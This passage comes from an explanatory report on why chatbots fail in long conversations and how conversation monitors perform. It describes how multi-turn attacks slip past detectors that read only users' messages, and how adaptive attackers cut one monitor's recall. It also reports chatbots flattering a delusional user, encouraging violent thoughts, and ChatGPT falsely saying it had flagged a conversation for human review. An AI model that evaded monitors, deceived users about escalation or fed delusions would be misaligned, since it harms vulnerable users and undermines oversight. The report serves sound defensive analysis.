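The exponentials come from attention, which gives more weight to text that resembles what the model has just written, and $T$ is a constant that scales them. The sum is the lead that the conversation provides. The second term is the amount that $n$ desirable sentences take away from it. Desirable sentences can reduce the lead if $D$ points in nearly the same direction as $B$ and is longer, because then even a desirable sentence aligns more strongly with $D$. The output tips when the lead reaches zero, which happens at

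$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B/T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B/T}},$$

rounded up to a whole number. If the sum is negative from the start, the output tips immediately. If $B \cdot B$ is larger than $B \cdot D$, desirable sentences reinforce each other and the output stays desirable.

The preprint gives a two-dimensional example with $B = (0.8, 0)$ and $D = (0.9, 0.5)$. The conversation contains two sentences at $(0.4, -0.3)$ and two more at $(0.2, 0.2)$, which lean toward $D$. With $T = 1$, the formula gives 0.14, so the output tips after one desirable sentence. If the second pair is at $(-0.2, -0.2)$ instead, the formula gives 3.3 and the output tips after four.

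In the formula, a harmless filler sentence that is equally close to both answers has $P_i \cdot B = P_i \cdot D$ and adds zero to the sum, so any amount of such filler should have no effect. The order of the earlier sentences shouldn't matter either, since a sum is the same in any order. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a demonstration in which GPT-2's answers about vaccines and self-harm depended on which question came first. This is consistent with the formula only because asking the questions in a different order leads to different replies, which then become part of the history.

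The physicists reduce a model's many layers and attention heads to one effective head, and each sentence to one vector. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula works best when one good and one bad answer dominate, and less well when several compete or the meaning depends on a negation. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the approach is "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He also objected that the physicists' model leaves out safety training, according to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*. Johnson replied that the tested models work on the same principles as advanced ones.

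The tests provide weaker evidence than the headlines about them suggest. Johnson and Huo put three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", to six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "it tips immediately" would have been right in 13. One of the two checks is also partly circular. It uses the same rule to predict an immediate tip and to observe one, namely whether the text's vector, after one new token, is at least as strongly aligned with $D$ as with $B$.

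The other check is independent because a language model and human readers classified the sentences by meaning. In 16 of 18 cases, it agreed with the vectors about whether undesirable output appeared, and both exceptions involved negation. But off-topic and garbled sentences also counted as undesirable, and models this small produce many of them. Each test was a single question with no earlier conversation, so the tests don't measure the effect of history.

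A companion preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), adds a 12-billion-parameter model and reports 19 correct cases out of 21. Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 out of 19, which matches the preprint's count when two borderline cases are excluded. For commercial chatbots, whose activations outsiders can't read, the preprint only compares general patterns, such as harm becoming more severe as a conversation escalates. Another paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), extends the theory to many tokens and layers.

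The companion preprint also analyses 207,443 chatbot turns from real conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Stanford researchers had already labelled each message. The odds of an undesirable reply (its probability divided by that of an acceptable reply) rose by a factor of 4.7 with the share of earlier content that was undesirable, and by a factor of 2.7 if the user's latest message was undesirable. The number of earlier messages made almost no difference (a factor of 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17).

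Johnson and Huo say that this pattern rules out length as the explanation, but it only counts against a simple version in which every extra turn raises the risk equally. A long conversation could first make a few replies worse, and those replies could then make later ones worse. An analysis that adjusts for earlier undesirable content would hide much of that effect. The size of each factor also depends on the units of measurement, so ranking the three factors proves little.

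The bigger difficulty is that someone in the middle of a delusion may bring it up on turn five and again on turn fifty, so bad replies would cluster in that person's conversations even if earlier replies had no influence on later ones. Bad replies also tended only weakly to follow one another. The correlation between neighbouring replies was 0.09, although this was far above what shuffled conversations produced. To test causation, researchers would have to change the earlier replies in a saved conversation and regenerate the next reply many times.

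### What each explanation accounts for

Repeated attempts account for a good part of the success of some multi-turn attacks. A high success rate reported without the number of tries or a description of the judge is poor evidence that history matters. Attackers learning from the replies probably explains some of the rest, since the methods that adapt to replies did best under equal budgets. It remains unclear how much deliberate escalation also changes the model's behaviour. SpecGuard's two-turn rules caught extra harmful dialogues, but a pattern across two turns can help a detector even if the first turn didn't cause the second reply.

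History explains failures without an attacker better than repeated attempts do. It explains the deletions after compaction, and in the split tasks, extra tries should have raised scores, but scores fell. The evidence is weaker for companion chatbots, because nobody has separated the effect of earlier replies from the effect of the user's condition.

A developer who finds a bad reply in a long conversation can rewrite the last message to stand alone and send it a hundred times, each time in a new conversation. If the bad reply appears as often as it does with the history, repeated single-message tests will find others like it. The chatbot answers the bank customer's question about the withdrawal fee correctly in a new conversation. If it still does so over many runs, the bank has to include the seven turns of insistence in its tests. A limit on questions per day wouldn't help, because the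 customer asks only once.

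## Do conversation monitors work on real traffic?

Many of the harmless conversations in published tests of monitors are much tidier than real ones because a language model wrote them. A bank's real customers ramble, joke, lose their temper and paste in whole letters. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues tested the same detector on synthetic and real conversations. It looked nearly perfect on the synthetic set, but at the same threshold flagged more than 90% of the real conversations.

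### The same attacks, different harmless conversations

The detector extends GradSafe, a method for single prompts. GradSafe takes a user's message, attaches a compliant reply ("Sure"), and calculates how each of the model's learned numbers would have to change to make that reply more likely. This list of changes is the gradient. GradSafe doesn't actually make the changes, and the model writes nothing. For unsafe requests, the gradient over a small group of the learned numbers tends to point in one characteristic direction. GradSafe stores the average direction for some known unsafe prompts, $g$, and compares the gradient of a new text $x$ with it:

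$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla(x),\, g\big).$$

A score of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

To score a conversation, the researchers slide a window over the user's messages and keep the highest score:

$$\max_t \; S(u_{t-W+1}, \ldots, u_t).$$

With a window of $W = 3$, GradSafe scores the user's first three messages as a single text, then messages two to four, and so on. A window of one is the any-turn rule. The largest window covers all the user's messages, which GradSafe scores once, as a single text. GradSafe never includes the chatbot's replies in the text it scores.

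The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The synthetic harmless set had 183 conversations from Gemini 2.5 Pro about subjects like cooking, travel and hobbies. The real set had 2,000 conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the attacks in length. These are the results for a window of three on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Synthetic harmless conversations | Real harmless conversations |
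|---|---:|---:|
| ROC-AUC | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Flagged at the threshold chosen on synthetic data | 8.7% (16 of 183) | 90.9% (1,817 of 2,000) |

The two sets differed in length as well as realism. Most synthetic conversations had only two turns, and the highest of two scores will usually be lower than the highest of ten. But when GradSafe scored all the messages together, giving each conversation a single score, the share flagged still rose from 15% to 91%, so the number of windows can't be the main cause, although longer texts may also score differently. Some WildChat conversations contained real jailbreak attempts, which the researchers deliberately left in, but these can't explain much of the rise either. If a tenth of the 2,000 conversations were attacks and the detector flagged them all, it would still have flagged about 90% of the rest.

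An operator can avoid the flood of alarms by setting the threshold on real conversations, but then the detector misses more attacks. With false positives limited to 10%, the best window caught 51% of the attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with single prompts. They tested five detectors on four models. Four of the detectors use a model's internals, and one checks only for unusual text. For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold so that about 5% of curated harmless prompts would raise an alarm. On real prompts from WildChat, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations, and for one detector, GradSafe, it ranged from 9.6% to 28.6%. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, so chance could explain a rate of 7% but not one of 28.6%. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to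 roughly 5%, but on one model it cut GradSafe's average detection rate across twelve kinds of attack from 75% to 35%.

By contrast, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that GradSafe flagged only 3 of 1,805 curated harmless prompts. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the test used a different threshold and different data, but a buyer who saw only this figure would expect almost no false alarms.

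### Does more history help or hurt?

Sheta and colleagues then compared window sizes on the real conversations and repeated the test with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. "Caught" is the share of attacks detected when the threshold allows 10% false positives.

| User messages scored together | Llama, ROC-AUC | Llama, caught | Qwen, ROC-AUC | Qwen, caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.561 | 14.5% |
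| Two | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.564 | 14.3% |
| Three | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.573 | 12.9% |
| All | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.591 | 9.7% |

On Llama, the detector did best when it scored one message at a time. Scoring everything together was the worst of these four settings, even for conversations with seven or more user messages, where its ROC-AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.86 when scoring one message at a time.

The researchers attribute this to dilution. A harmful message pushes the gradient toward $g$. When GradSafe scores it as one text with the harmless messages around it, they pull the combined gradient away from $g$ and hide the harmful message.

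The Qwen results complicate this explanation. ROC-AUC was highest when GradSafe scored the whole history together, the reverse of the order on Llama. But all the Qwen scores are close to guessing, and the reversal disappears at the false-positive limit an operator might set. At that limit, scoring single messages caught 14.5% of attacks, while scoring the whole history caught 9.7%, slightly worse than flagging conversations at random. These results give little reason to prefer long windows on Qwen, and they show that a method that works tolerably on one model can be nearly worthless on another. Thresholds also transferred badly. The synthetic threshold from Llama flagged between 39% and 83% of the real harmless conversations on Qwen, depending on the window.

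The detector did even worse against automated escalation. On 149 successful attacks by the Crescendo method, its ROC-AUC on Llama was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for a window of three, which means the attacks usually scored lower than harmless conversations. The user's messages in these attacks were polite and formal, and the harmful material was in the chatbot's replies, which the detector doesn't read. The attacks were also short, averaging about three user messages, so many harmless conversations had more windows and more chances of a high score. This difference in length is not the main reason for the poor result, because scoring the whole history once still gave 0.32. The guard model Llama Guard 3, also given only the users' messages, had a ROC-AUC below 0.5 on both kinds of attack.

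Sheta and colleagues tried subtracting the effect of the surrounding context, removing the directions typical of harmless conversations, and building the reference direction from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts. None of these three repairs beat the plain window of three. The multi-turn reference would matter most for monitors trained on conversations, but its test used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to rule out a benefit.

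The gradient study is a good reason not to paste a long history into a detector made for single prompts, but it is weak evidence against monitors trained on conversations. GradSafe never learned how to combine messages, so it cannot give the harmful one more weight. The hierarchical transformer did learn this, and its recall fell when its developers replaced the learned comparison with a plain average, which is consistent with dilution. Qiu and Li's detector also raised fewer false alarms when it had the earlier messages. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, also found that those working on whole sessions tended to produce fewer false positives.

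Trained monitors still need thresholds that suit real users. Mishra and colleagues set each of their detectors to catch 90% of the attacks in their own synthetic test, then ran it on about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users. Their main trained detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of these conversations, depending on which version of the synthetic test they used to set the threshold. They had already removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, so the rate on unfiltered traffic could be higher.

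Two of their other detectors flagged none of the ShareGPT conversations. One was the fixed mix of three signals, which had barely separated harmful from harmless sessions in the synthetic test. To catch 90% of the attacks there, it must have flagged many harmless sessions too. Since it flagged no ShareGPT conversations, it seems to have been responding to something found only in synthetic sessions, so an operator couldn't expect it to catch real attacks.

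### Length can look like an attack

Suppose the attacks in a test set have five to nine turns, the harmless conversations have two to six, and every length within each range is equally common. A detector that counts turns and ignores the text ranks the attack above the harmless conversation in 22 of the 25 possible pairings of lengths and ties in two. Counting each tie as half, its ROC-AUC is 0.92.

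A trained detector can pick up the same cue without its developers noticing. Many measurements grow as a conversation continues, including the total number of suspicious words, the highest score so far and how far the subject has moved. Deleting the turn count from the detector's input doesn't remove these measurements.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, measured how strong the cue can be. They generated 7,525 escalating attacks on four models and turned each message into a vector, so that each conversation formed a path through a space of meanings. Simple classifiers used the shape of the path to tell whether the attack had succeeded, with a ROC-AUC of 0.991. This score was almost entirely due to length, because an attack stopped when it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed attack used all eight allowed turns. Removing the turn count left the score at 0.991, because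 the total length of the path carried the same information.

They then excluded conversations shorter than six turns and cut the rest to their first six. ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Given only the first two turns of these conversations, a classifier still scored 0.61, so the early turns contain some information about the outcome. But precision was about 30% in a set where 22% of the attacks succeeded, only a modest improvement on flagging at random.

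The six-turn test also leaves out most successful attacks. Based on the published percentages, it included nearly all of the roughly 2,290 failures but only about 640 of the 5,240 successes, the slowest eighth. The typical success ended before turn six, and the test doesn't show whether the method could have detected it from its path. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the ROC-AUC of 0.70 measures how well the method separates successful attacks from failed ones, not attackers from customers.

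The dangerous conversations in this study were the short ones, whereas in the test of DeepContext, the recurrent detector, the attacks were longer than the harmless conversations. A detector that learned to rely on length from one of these sets would be wrong on the other. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in one collection of people's attempts to elicit harmful replies, the most harmful conversations were only slightly longer than the most harmless ones, with a large overlap. In live use, a monitor can't use the final length anyway, because the conversation is still going on.

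Researchers can remove the length cue by matching conversation lengths, as Sheta and colleagues did with their real conversations. *SafeDream* removes topic as a cue too. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, and three classifiers checked that it contained nothing harmful. But this makes every harmless conversation synthetic, so the false-positive rate may not carry over to real users.

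### When attacks are rare

Corll's peak-and-accumulation formula had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.20%, the latter measured mostly on real harmless conversations. If a service handled a million conversations and one in 1,000 was hostile, a monitor with those rates would flag about 908 hostile conversations and about 12,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
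| Hostile | 908 | 92 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 11,988 | 987,012 | 999,000 |
| Total | 12,896 | 987,104 | 1,000,000 |

Only 908 of the 12,896 alarms are justified, a precision of about 7%. If $\pi$ is the share of hostile conversations, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Few operators know $\pi$ for their own service, so here is the same calculation at four rates:

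| Hostile conversations | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---:|
| 8 in 100 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

The top row comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which cites two studies of real user data and puts malicious requests at about 8% of all requests to deployed chatbots. At that rate, false alarms would be a minor problem. But the figure counts requests rather than conversations, and a free public chatbot probably attracts more people who want to break it than a bank's chatbot. The rate of one in 1,000 is also an assumption. An operator can estimate its own rate by having people label a random sample of conversations, including ones the monitor didn't flag.

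*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports the same calculation for detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls instead of chats. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real attack. Precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary ones and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A bank and a cyber-security training company with the same share of attackers could therefore get very different results from the same detector.

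A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still have a recall of zero at a low false-positive rate. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. ROC-AUC is then 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly this result on Llama 3, where a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.918 for one kind of attack caught 0.2% of those attacks at a nominal 5% false-positive rate. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read model internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their average ROC-AUC reached 0.96.

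### What a second check would have to achieve

If one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, a detector with 90.8% recall needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.09%, about a thirteenth of Corll's, for half of its alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 2,000 independent harmless conversations. Even if a monitor raised no alarm on 2,000, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 0.15%.

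Alternatively, the operator can send every flagged conversation to a second, more expensive detector. If this detector recognises 90% of the hostile conversations it receives, it confirms 817 of the 908 true alarms, and the recall of the whole system is about 82%.

| Precision wanted | False alarms the second check may confirm | As a share of the 11,988 it receives |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 817 | 6.8% |
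| 90% | 91 | 0.76% |

The second detector would need a false-positive rate of 6.8% on harmless conversations that the first has already wrongly flagged, which is likely to be harder than achieving that rate on ordinary conversations. Many of Corll's false alarms, for instance, came from role-play and fiction. A second detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations might wrongly flag 20% of those the first got wrong. It would then confirm about 2,400 false alarms, and precision would be only 25%. If it made the same mistakes as the first detector, it would remove no false alarms.

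The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. If the first looks for suspicious phrases in the user's messages, the second could check whether the chatbot's replies gave any real help. The operator also has to measure the second check's error rates on conversations that the first flagged, because its published rates come from a different mix of conversations.

Cost is less of an obstacle. The second detector runs only on the 1.3% of conversations that the first one flags, so even if it costs 100 times as much per conversation, it adds about 1.3 times the cost of the first. Anthropic's weapons classifiers work this way, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, reports that Google DeepMind independently described a very similar design in the same month.

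A second check can't recover the 92 attacks that the first one missed. To catch some of them, the operator can lower the first detector's threshold and let the second check handle the extra false alarms. If the first detector caught 97% of attacks and flagged 5% of harmless conversations, the second check would receive about 51,000 conversations. If it still caught 90% of the attacks it received, the system would catch 87% of all attacks instead of 82%. But to reach 50% precision, the second check could now wrongly flag at most 1.7% of the harmless conversations it received.

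### Why published scores are hard to compare

Researchers test their monitors on different conversations, and they don't even agree on what a monitor is supposed to find:

| Test | What counts as positive | What counts as negative |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard on SafeDialBench | A dialogue with an unsafe reply | A dialogue without one |
| Hu and colleagues | A jailbreak conversation, collected or synthetic | A conversation from one of five dialogue collections, or a synthetic one made to resemble an attack |
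| *SafeDream* | An automated attack | A synthetic conversation on the same topic |
| Sheta and colleagues | A jailbreak written by a person | A synthetic or WildChat conversation |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | An attack that succeeded | An attack that failed |

If a user attempts a jailbreak and the chatbot refuses throughout, the conversation counts as a negative in the first and last rows. A monitor that flags every attempt would be penalised in those rows, though some operators would want that alarm. Some test examples are also mislabelled. Mishra and colleagues warn that the supposed negatives in one public test contain many direct attacks, so flagging them shouldn't count as a false alarm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on.

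When attacks come from one collection and harmless conversations from another, a detector can learn to tell the collections apart rather than recognise attacks. Differences in spelling, formatting or typical subjects may be enough. Hu and colleagues reduced this risk by adding synthetic harmless conversations with features of an attack, such as growing complexity, changes of topic and unusual length, but their attacks and harmless conversations still came largely from different sources.

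In the tool-call study by Abbasi and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.999 on one set of synthetic agent sessions and 0.996 on a second benchmark when trained there. But when the researchers trained it on the first set and tested it on the second, it scored 0.520. The classifier had learned accidental features of each dataset instead of signs of a hijacked agent. In the first set, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions and under 5% of attacked ones because of how the sessions had been generated. In the second, five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every successful attack and in no harmless session.

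None of the detectors trained on the first benchmark did better than chance on the second. A general-purpose language model with written instructions, trained on neither, scored 0.93, which suggests that judging what the agent is doing transfers better than learned surface patterns. At a 2% attack rate, though, most of its alarms were still false, with a precision of only 10% using Llama 3.3 and 32% using Claude Sonnet 5.5.

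**Attackers who don't adapt.** Most of these tests replay attacks that people or programs wrote without knowing about the monitor. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that only one tested attackers who adapt to the monitor. In their own experiment, changing a single feature that an attacker controls cut one detector's recall from 77% to 3%, although they didn't check whether the altered attacks still worked. *HE-Guardrail* notes that guardrails for whole sessions also remain vulnerable to adaptive multi-turn attacks. Recall measured on recorded attacks is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of recall against determined attackers.

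**The tests included few long conversations.** Dialogues in the SafeDream test averaged about five turns, as did SpecGuard's. Longer conversations are a particular concern when the monitor is a language model, because it is also subject to context rot. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found the effect even on tasks as simple as copying a series of repeated words. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) reported that leading models reviewing long records of coding agents missed dangerous actions more often after long harmless stretches, and that actions in the middle were the hardest to catch.

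Some models monitor long conversations much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors of agent sessions between 2 and 64 turns long. Two lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as the sessions grew, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. All seven did well on short sessions, and those results gave no indication of which two would fail on longer ones. Averaging the seven would have shown a gentle decline, which hardly any of them had. A company choosing a monitor for a companion chatbot therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use on conversations as long as its users have.

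## What happens after an alarm in a long conversation

Even a monitor with few false alarms helps only if the operator responds well to its alarms. In two cases that began in 2025, operators had plenty of warning without better detection. In one, the user himself wrote to the company repeatedly. In the other, the company's own system flagged the account, and about a dozen employees debated what to do.

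### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. He came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet, and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks and ChatGPT exchanged more than a million words over 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day.

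For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He used classifiers for studying users' emotional well-being that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published in March 2025. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

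Adler's analysis shows that OpenAI had classifiers that would have flagged the replies, but it isn't publicly known whether the company was running them at the time. OpenAI had called the work with MIT a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers in practice. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which doesn't necessarily mean that an alarm went off and OpenAI ignored it.

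Flagging Brooks's conversation afterwards is also easier than finding it among millions. A person planning a holiday may get a long string of agreeable replies too. Suppose the flags are independent and an operator raises an alarm when a classifier flags at least 15 of the last 20 replies. If the classifier flags 85% of replies, as it did for Brooks, a block of 20 sets off the alarm about 93% of the time. If it flags 30% of replies in ordinary conversations, only about one harmless block in 23,000 sets off the alarm, but if it flags 70%, about 42% of them do. The operator can't learn from one conversation that went wrong whether the rate in ordinary conversations is closer to 30% or 70%.

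Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found much the same pattern in 391,562 messages from 19 users, with signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. All the logs came from users who had reported psychological harm, or from their families, so they don't provide a rate for unharmed users either. The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, and when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. A monitor can react to a single message like these, whereas agreement becomes worrying only when it continues for a long time.

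When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, he told it to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and a few hours later it said the conversation was "marked for human review". Neither statement was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and has no access to any automatic flags. False assurances like these are dangerous because a user who believes them may stop trying to reach staff.

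Brooks persisted and wrote to OpenAI's support team about "a deeply troubling experience". The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and manage its memories. He asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team and got general advice about chatbots making mistakes. His third message was more detailed, but it didn't get a reply that addressed what had happened either. His emails gave OpenAI at least as clear an alarm as any classifier could have. Brooks had already broken free by then, so a better response would mainly have helped other users.

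### What OpenAI has changed

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break from long chats (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*). Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

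In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that many users hated this when it moved them from GPT-4o to GPT-5. By October, OpenAI was reporting that its updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

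OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes from May 2026. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs when it answers a later request. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

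OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the change, but if they improved by 50%, they were at most 67%, because the new rates can't exceed 100%. If the company means percentage points, they were at most 50%. So before the update, the model must have failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is hard to reconcile with a reliability of over 95%, but the two tests probably used different conversations, since the newer one concentrated on danger that becomes clear only gradually.

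All these figures come from OpenAI. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a post in which Adler warns that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Some evidence of improvement comes from outside the company. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with a simulated delusional user. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that the newer ChatGPT model and Claude responded with more restraint, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions.

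### What each response prevents and costs

An operator can respond to an alarm in several ways, or limit long conversations without waiting for one:

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost to a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the reply | The user receiving a particular harmful answer | A legitimate question goes unanswered |
| Restart with a clean history | Earlier turns influencing later replies | The user has to explain everything again |
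| Cap the length | Failures that need a history longer than the cap | Long tasks become difficult for everyone |
| Suggest a break | Some very long sessions, if the user agrees | A short interruption |
| Send the case to human review | Automatic penalties for a detector's mistakes | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Suspend the account | Further use of that account | The user loses the service |

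OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as violations, and SpecGuard's buffer lets an operator do the same. Blocking works best when a single reply would do the harm. An operator that withheld every overly agreeable reply to Brooks would have blocked most of the conversation without telling him why his theory was wrong. Blocking can also stop useful work. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

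**Restarting with a clean history** might have helped Brooks. He broke free of the delusion after describing it to Google's chatbot Gemini. An extract from the New York Times in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) attributes this to Gemini receiving the whole fantastic story in its first message, rather than helping to build it gradually. This is plausible, but Gemini is also a different model and might simply have been more sceptical. That is less likely given that it did badly in the later test with the simulated delusional user, although the versions may have differed. A better test would have been to send the same summary to ChatGPT in many new conversations.

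The new conversation also has to be free of the old material. One user in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into several conversations. Stored memory can carry over old material without any effort from the user. But deleting everything is also dangerous, because a new chat looks harmless even if the user mentioned suicide in the previous one. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry over the warning without the rest of the conversation.

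**Capping the length** of conversations requires no detector, so it can't miss a long one. In February 2023 Microsoft found that very long sessions confused the model behind its new Bing chat, so it limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

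Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* says the company's internal testing would not typically have found such long chats, and that many users wanted them back. By 25 March the limits had risen to 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Today, a cap like the original one would make most coding agents useless and still allow some attacks. Digital Trends reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns.

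An operator can also restrict long conversations only for some users. Character.ai, a platform for chatting with fictional characters, told CNN that its service for under-18s prohibits open-ended conversations. Straight Arrow cites a report that users were leaving the platform after some of its safety changes made the bots less compelling. The risk of losing users gives companies a commercial reason to prefer milder measures.

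A break reminder is a small inconvenience to a harmless user, but it is easy to dismiss. A chatbot that ends every reply with another question or offer of help also works against the reminder. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends giving people more natural ways out of a conversation. Adler suggests that chatbots ask fewer follow-up questions and that companies nudge users to start new chats.

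### Human review and suspension

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company banned it. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, about a dozen employees debated whether to do more, and some urged managers to warn the police. OpenAI decided against warning them. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia.

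In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had considered referring the account to the police but found no sign of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. The company also argued that reporting too many users causes harm, because unannounced police visits can be distressing and raise privacy concerns.

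Judging the threshold fairly, without relying on hindsight, would require knowing how many other flagged accounts looked equally worrying and led to nothing. A warning might also have failed to prevent the attack. But the case is strong evidence against blaming detection alone, because the detector had found the account and people had looked at it about eight months before the killings.

The attacker got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

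OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that enforcement may include banning a user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI now says that its criteria for telling the police are flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. More flexible criteria should catch some dangerous users whom strict ones would miss, but may also lead reviewers to report more harmless users who write violent fiction or vent their anger.

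Suspending an account can also come too late, because the user keeps any instructions the chatbot has already given. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and it had no legal duty to do so. To prevent this kind of harm, the operator has to withhold the reply before the user reads it.

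### Patterns across several conversations

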